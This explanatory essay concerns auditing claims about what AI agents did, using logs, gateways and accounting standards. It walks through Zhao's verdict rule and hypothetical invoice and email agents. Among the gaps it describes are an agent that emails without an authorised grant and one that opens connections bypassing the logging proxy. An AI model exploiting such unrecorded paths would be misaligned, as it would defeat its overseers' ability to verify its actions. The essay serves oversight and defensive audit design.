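The claim "Our agent is safe" doesn't specify a period, a policy version, the records that would settle it or a decision rule. The invoice firm's claim that every payment in March met its rules specifies the period but not the other three. An auditable version would be "Every payment that the invoice agent made from the supplier account between 1 and 31 March met version 6 of the payment policy." The firm would also state that the bank's statement and the gateway's log settle the claim, and identify who writes each record.

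Under Zhao's decision rule, the claim is contradicted if the required records establish that the agent took an action within the claim's scope that broke the policy. If the breach is an absence, such as a missing approval, the log that should contain the approval must be complete. The claim is supported if every action in scope met the policy and there is evidence that the records captured them all. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Even a well-specified claim can be undecidable, for instance because a server lost a log.

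Zhao advises auditors to agree on the decision rule with the operator before examining any records. Otherwise, an operator who learns of one awkward payment could propose a narrower definition of "payment" that excludes it.

### The March email case

Zhao's teaching case follows one claim through five states of evidence. A firm's agent reads a folder of legal documents, then summarises and emails them. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email".

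Its policy P-7, version 3, is more specific. Each external email with an attachment must fall within a grant, a permission from the authorization server. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The auditable claim is that the agent met this policy in March whenever it emailed an attachment to an external address. This claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once.

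Three logs are relevant to the claim: the one the agent writes itself, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. Every external email must pass through the gateway.

| State | Evidence | Finding | March claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any domain and includes an approval step | Nothing about any email | undecidable |
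| B | All three logs agree on one email, and a person approved its grant three seconds before the agent sent it | This email met P-7 | still needs every other delivery matched |
| C | A user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the complete server log has no grant | This email broke P-7 | contradicted |
| D | The agent's log names no grant for an email, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email | no change |
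| E | The gateway delivered four emails from the agent's account, and the agent's signed log lists three | Undecidable for the fourth email | no change |

In state A, the auditor can still report that the agent has more access than it needs, since its task involves only one outside lawyer. This finding concerns the configuration, which does not record what the agent sent.

State C settles the claim, but the verdict depends on how the firm defined approval. The chat window logged a confirmation under the user's name, so in everyday language a person may well have approved the email. But P-7 requires a grant from the server, and the confirmation isn't one. Zhao cites the Internet Engineering Task Force's draft on agent authorization, which states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". An auditor should print the firm's original statement next to the auditable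 claim, because a reader who sees only "contradicted" might conclude that nobody approved the email.

States D and E are worth reporting even after state C has settled the claim. In state D, the lost log is a record-keeping failure, which Zhao would report separately from the verdict. In state E, a person may have used the agent's account, the log may have lost an entry, or the agent may have taken a route that the log doesn't cover. In the worksheet, Zhao turns these gaps into requests for an identifier on every email to link the logs, a gateway record of which client sent each email, and a check for a grant before delivery.

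Even if the firm had kept every record, the logs could not show what the user understood when they clicked the confirmation, or who is legally responsible for the email.

Zhao constructed the records and has not tested the method on real ones. The proposed test would start with complete records and known violations, then delete fields or whole logs and count how often auditors still reached the right verdict, which would sometimes be "undecidable".

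### What accountants already do

Zhao adapted the idea of an auditable claim from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the general standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) for assurance work other than financial audits and reviews. The standard is still in use, and IAASB (2026) amended its rules on outside experts for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

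Before accepting an engagement, an accountant must check that the criteria are suitable and expect to obtain the necessary evidence. If the client's restrictions would prevent the accountant from reaching a conclusion, the accountant must normally refuse the work. An auditor of the invoice agent should therefore ask on the first day whether the bank will provide its own list of payments.

ISAE 3000 distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the accountant reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively, for example that the payments met the policy in all material respects. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything has come to light that suggests a material misstatement.

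The wording of limited assurance is dangerous when an agent's logs are patchy, because "nothing came to our attention" is true of any path that leaves no record, whatever the agent did on it. The standard requires limited assurance to be meaningful, which means it should raise the reader's confidence by more than a trivial amount. Reading a log cannot do that for a path the log doesn't cover. Limited assurance suits a claim for which the evidence exists but the auditor has examined less of it than reasonable assurance would require.

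When the evidence doesn't exist or the auditor cannot get it, there is a scope limitation. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, which applies to financial audits, sets out the possible opinions:

| Problem | Effects material but not pervasive | Effects material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a misstatement | qualified opinion | adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not obtain enough evidence | qualified opinion | disclaimer of opinion |

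Effects are pervasive if they extend beyond particular items, or if the items they are confined to could make up a substantial part of the whole. An auditor who issues a qualified opinion gives the conclusion "except for" the problem, while one who issues a disclaimer states that they give no opinion and why. The Irish regulator's version, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), keeps the same two grounds for modifying an opinion.

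If the invoice firm's bank cannot supply its records for 12 March, the auditor could conclude that the agent's payments met the policy except for the possible effects of any payments made that day. If there is no bank statement at all and the agent can bypass the gateway, the auditor should issue a disclaimer. ISA 705 rules out softer wording such as "subject to" because it is not clear or forceful enough.

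An auditor may also find a breach when some of the evidence is missing, as Zhao's auditor does. ISAE 3000 then requires the report to describe both the breach and the missing evidence, so the firm cannot use the lost log to distract from the unapproved email.

This framework also covers completeness, which financial auditors test as a separate assertion under ISA 315. Zhao explains that they start from an independent source, such as a third party's confirmation, and trace its items into the company's books. For the invoice agent, an auditor would take the bank's list of payments and look for each one in the gateway's log.

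SOC 2 reports have a convention for activities outside the auditor's reach. In these reports, accountants examine a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A company that relies on a subservice organisation, such as a cloud host, can use the "carve-out" method to exclude that organisation's controls. The report then describes the services the subservice organisation provides and the types of controls the company assumes it has. An auditor could also carve out the company that provides the agent's model. The reader would know what the auditor excluded and could ask that company for its own report. No such report exists for a connection that a script made to an unknown host, so if the auditor excludes that connection, nobody else will have examined it.

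### A limit of auditing or a gap at this firm

The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 200* describes the reasonable assurance an audit provides as high but not absolute, because most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Managers may also withhold information, intentionally or not, so an auditor can never be certain of having all of it. The standard calls these inherent limitations of an audit.

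Most of an agent's unobserved paths don't belong under the same heading. Every audit faces the possibility that several people colluded to forge the bank's statement. But the invoice agent can open a connection that bypasses the proxy because of how this firm set up its network, which the firm could change next week. If this unobserved path could materially affect the claim, it is a scope limitation and should change the conclusion.

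The distinction also affects where the auditor puts the caveat. ISAE 3000 requires the conclusion to be clearly separated from explanations that don't affect it. An "Other Matter" paragraph, for example, must make clear that it doesn't modify the conclusion. A caveat about an unrecorded route to the bank doesn't belong there, because readers could reasonably take the conclusion above it as unqualified.

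### Where the comparison with financial audits fails

Most transactions in a company's books also appear in someone else's, such as a customer's or a bank's. An agent's actions often have no such second record. If the invoice agent copies a file, the only record may be the one its harness writes. An auditor can borrow ISA 315's procedure for testing completeness, but the independent source it needs may not exist.

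Auditors of agents also find it harder than financial auditors to judge whether the effects of a gap are confined. If the records for one warehouse are missing, a financial auditor can often estimate how much stock it could have held, but an unlogged connection could have carried a software update or the whole customer file. Auditors of agents will probably have to disclaim an opinion more often than financial auditors, unless firms ask them about narrower matters.

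The invoice firm could ask narrower questions, because ISAE 3000 allows separate conclusions on separate aspects of the subject. It could request one conclusion on payments and another on disclosures, and it should do so from the start. Under ISA 705, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on a company's accounts as a whole cannot give a clean opinion on one item of those accounts in the same report, because that would contradict the disclaimer. Similarly, an auditor who is engaged to report on "everything the agent did" and disclaims a conclusion on the whole could find it hard to use good evidence about payments.

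In a financial audit, a misstatement is material if it could reasonably influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. A €920 error in a ledger of €1.2 million would usually be immaterial. But a €920 payment to an unlisted supplier makes the claim "every payment met the policy" false, and it may reveal a way for the agent to pay anyone. Zhao's verdicts have no materiality threshold, so a single small breach results in "contradicted". An accountant might still conclude that the payments met the policy in all material respects. The auditor should report the breach either way and say which standard the conclusion follows.

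The financial auditing standard ISA 200 excludes from its definition of audit risk the chance of reporting a misstatement that isn't there, because that risk is "ordinarily insignificant". The equivalent risk is serious in audits of AI agents. An auditor could report a breach that the agent did not commit because a clerk shares the agent's account or because the log recording an approval was lost.

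### What the logging rules require

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to have automatic logs that can record events that help identify when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. Logs for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data must meet a more specific minimum, which includes the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

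Article 12 will apply to the invoice agent only if its use counts as high-risk. Even then, it doesn't require a second record from an independent writer, a coverage rate, or a test of whether the agent can act without leaving an entry. A provider could therefore comply with Article 12 and still leave the organisation using the system unable to support a claim about every payment.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are also insufficient because many serious failures come from how people and AI systems work together, for instance when it is unclear who was supposed to check a result. The paper therefore proposes a minimum record of these interactions. This would help answer questions such as what the approver in the March case had seen, but it would not help with an action that no component recorded.

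Two technical standards on logging are close to publication. According to Zhao, ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, has been at the final-draft stage since 28 August 2026. The European draft prEN 18229-1, the logging part of a framework on trustworthy AI, was awaiting approval at the end of September. Zhao could not read either text and so does not assess whether they require evidence that a log is complete. An auditor should check this before accepting conformity with either standard as such evidence.

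The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft (AIMS) is more detailed but at an earlier stage. Its working group published version 00 in September 2026, and it creates no legal duty. It is meant to let people reconstruct an agent's behaviour and authorization afterwards. It requires versioned policies that people can review, but each organisation still has to write the policy and decide what counts as compliance. The draft's tamper-evident records must include at least seven fields, but none of these covers an action's arguments, such as an email's recipient.

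Zhao suggests that future guidance should ask each organisation to name a second logging system, such as a gateway, for every class of action with serious consequences, and to compare the two logs routinely. Of Zhao's proposals, this would be the most useful for checking that records are complete, because it supplies the independent source that an agent's log usually lacks. It would still not show whether the agent could bypass both systems.

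### What the statement should contain

Brömme proposes stating, for each piece of evidence, the event it concerns, the property it supports, the mechanism behind it, the assumptions it needs, the threat it addresses, and what it doesn't establish. For example, a signed and timestamped record of a human approval supports the claim that someone recorded an approval, and it guards against later denial or alteration. It relies on the approver's key having been valid, and it doesn't establish that the person had the authority to approve.

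An auditor can apply the same discipline to a whole conclusion. Suppose the invoice firm has three bank accounts, and only the agent pays from the supplier account. The auditor's statement for April could contain the following:

| Item | Entry for April |
|---|---|
| Resources and period | The firm's three bank accounts, 1 to 30 April; payment policy version 6 |
| Paths recorded | Payments from the supplier account, on the bank's statement and in the gateway's log |
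| Paths closed, and how tested | Payments from the other two accounts. The bank's list of credentials for April shows none that the agent could use. On 1, 15 and 29 April the bank refused test payments with the agent's and the gateway's keys, and accepted one with the finance director's key |
| Paths neither recorded nor closed | Connections that bypass the proxy; file changes on remote servers; the content of messages to the model's provider |
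| Coverage rate and source of the total | The gateway logged 637 of the 640 payments on the bank's statement (99.5%). The proxy logged 11,400 of the 12,000 connections that the firewall counted (95%) |
| Writers | The bank; the platform team, for the gateway and proxy; the network team, for the firewall; the agent's own team, for the harness's trace |
| What would void the conclusion | Evidence that the bank's statement or list of credentials was incomplete, or that someone misused a key |

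The conclusion could then read:

> Every payment that the invoice agent made from the firm's three bank accounts in April complied with version 6 of the payment policy. The auditor reaches no conclusion on whether the agent disclosed suppliers' data. The agent opened 600 connections to unrecorded destinations, and no control blocked them.

The auditor can still reach the first conclusion even though three payments are missing from the gateway's log, because the bank's statement shows their recipients and amounts, and the auditor checked them against the policy. Likewise, under ISA 705, being unable to carry out one procedure is not a scope limitation if another procedure provides the evidence. The missing entries are still a fault in the gateway, and the coverage rate shows it.

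The row on closed paths should list the configuration in force and the dates of any changes. The auditor also needs to know that the agent under examination is the one that ran. To check this, Zhao would compare the identifiers in the run's records with the versions that were in force of the model, the tool descriptions, and controls such as approval steps.

Changes after 30 April don't affect a conclusion about April, but they limit how far anyone can apply it to later dates. If the firm installs a new model, adds a tool or changes its network rules on 4 May, the April tests no longer show that the agent can't reach the other accounts. The statement should also list these changes and say that once one occurs, readers must stop relying on it as evidence of the current situation. If facts about April come to light later that might have changed the report, ISAE 3000 requires the accountant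 to respond appropriately.

The auditor should also ask the firm to confirm in writing that it has disclosed every agent, credential and account it knows of. ISAE 3000 requires a similar confirmation that the client has provided all the relevant information it is aware of. A written confirmation makes someone responsible for looking, but it can't reveal an agent the firm has forgotten, and the auditor must still compare it with the other evidence.

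An auditor who used a language model to read any of the logs should say so in the statement. Brömme treats an AI auditor's finding as another claim that needs evidence, and would record which log entries the AI auditor examined, the policy version, and the AI auditor's model or prompt configuration. Someone can then repeat the review or check a sample by hand.

### Three claims rewritten

Firms often want a single sentence for a customer or a board. The April evidence supports several useful ones, but not the following three.

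**"No unauthorised actions occurred."** This covers everything the agent did, including actions that nobody recorded. It also leaves open who had to authorise what. A defensible version would be:

> In April, every payment the agent made from our bank accounts went to an approved supplier and was for €5,000 or less. An auditor checked this against the bank's records. We do not know where 600 of the agent's 12,000 outgoing connections went.

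The firm's sales team will dislike the last sentence, but without it a customer who cares about confidential data could easily mistake the good news about payments for reassurance about disclosures.

**"Every action is logged."** To support this, Zhao would require a record of each external action with its arguments, compared in both directions with an independent record that every relevant action must reach. Even then, the auditor could not confirm that no action bypassed all the recorded paths. The firm could write:

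> In April, our gateway logged 637 of the 640 payments on the bank's statement, and our proxy logged 95% of the agent's outgoing connections. We do not log the changes the agent makes on remote servers.

**"Our logs are tamper-proof."** Signatures and checkpoints can support only a claim about changes to existing entries. Suppose the platform team signs the gateway's entries and deposits a checkpoint with an outside service every evening. The firm could then write:

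> An auditor compared April's gateway log with the checkpoints and found no changes made after each evening's deposit. This check cannot detect changes made earlier the same day or payments that the gateway never recorded.

Some firms will object that all three replacements are longer than the originals. A firm that needs a short sentence can narrow the subject instead. For example, the auditor can defend "Every payment the agent made in April met our payment policy" as long as the sentence links directly to the policy version, the accounts and the evidence.

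### Whether such statements are worth writing

Readers may learn to skip the caveats. Financial audit reports routinely explain that reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, which tells a reader nothing about a particular company. "Monitoring may not capture all agent activity" would be just as uninformative, because it is true of nearly every firm in every month. A lazy auditor could even use it to excuse skipping necessary work. ISA 200 states that inherent limitations don't justify accepting evidence that is less than persuasive. According to a circular from ICAP, Pakistan's institute of chartered accountants, the revised auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240, makes the same point.

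A useful caveat, unlike boilerplate, would have to change if the firm changed its set-up. "The agent opened 600 connections to unrecorded destinations" meets this test because the firm can send those connections through the proxy and report zero next month. The layout should stay the same from month to month. ISA 705 favours consistent reports because they make unusual circumstances easier to spot. Printing last month's figure beside this month's would also help, since a reader who skips a paragraph may still notice that 600 has become 4,000. It is uncertain whether any of this changes what readers do. Zhao's proposed test would measure whether auditors reach the right verdict, not whether managers act on it.

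A manager might also complain that "undecidable" is no answer. If the manager must choose on Monday whether to raise the agent's payment limit from €5,000 to €20,000, declining to raise it is also a decision.

The complaint is fair if the auditor stops at the verdict. Zhao's rule requires the auditor to name the missing record, which often gives the manager something to do before Monday, such as asking the bank for a statement. The auditor can also work out whether the uncertainty matters to the manager's decision. Whether the agent can pay without the gateway bears directly on its payment limit, but which files it changed on a remote server may matter little. If the missing record cannot be recovered, the auditor can still give the manager a range or a probability to act on, stating the assumption behind it separately so that the estimate isn't mistaken for a finding.

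Some would treat a missing record as a violation, and a stronger argument for doing so is that the operator chooses what to log. An operator who loses the log of a bad month gets "undecidable", while a careful competitor with the same bad month gets "contradicted". Unless losing the log has consequences, operators can benefit from keeping poor records. Zhao raises the question for discussion but does not settle it.

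Auditing standards already consider why evidence is missing. Under ISA 200, a manager's refusal to provide a requested confirmation is itself evidence. ISA 705 distinguishes records destroyed by events beyond the company's control from a manager's refusal to let the auditor contact a bank. After a refusal, the auditor must ask the managers to lift the restriction, take the matter to those who oversee them if they won't, and look for another way to obtain the evidence. The refusal may also affect the auditor's assessment of the risk of fraud. If the effects could be severe enough, the auditor should withdraw where possible.

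A missing record is still not proof of a breach. In state D of the March case, a person may well have approved the email. It is better for the auditor to report only the findings, which here are "undecidable" and, separately, a failure to keep the required record. A contract or a regulator can then set a penalty for that failure, such as suspending the agent's authority to make payments until logging works again.

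Such a rule would be fair only if it was in force beforehand and the operator could have kept the record. It is reasonable to expect the invoice firm to keep its gateway's log, but not the internal records of someone else's remote service. The firm can, however, choose not to give its agent access to a service whose owner won't share those records.
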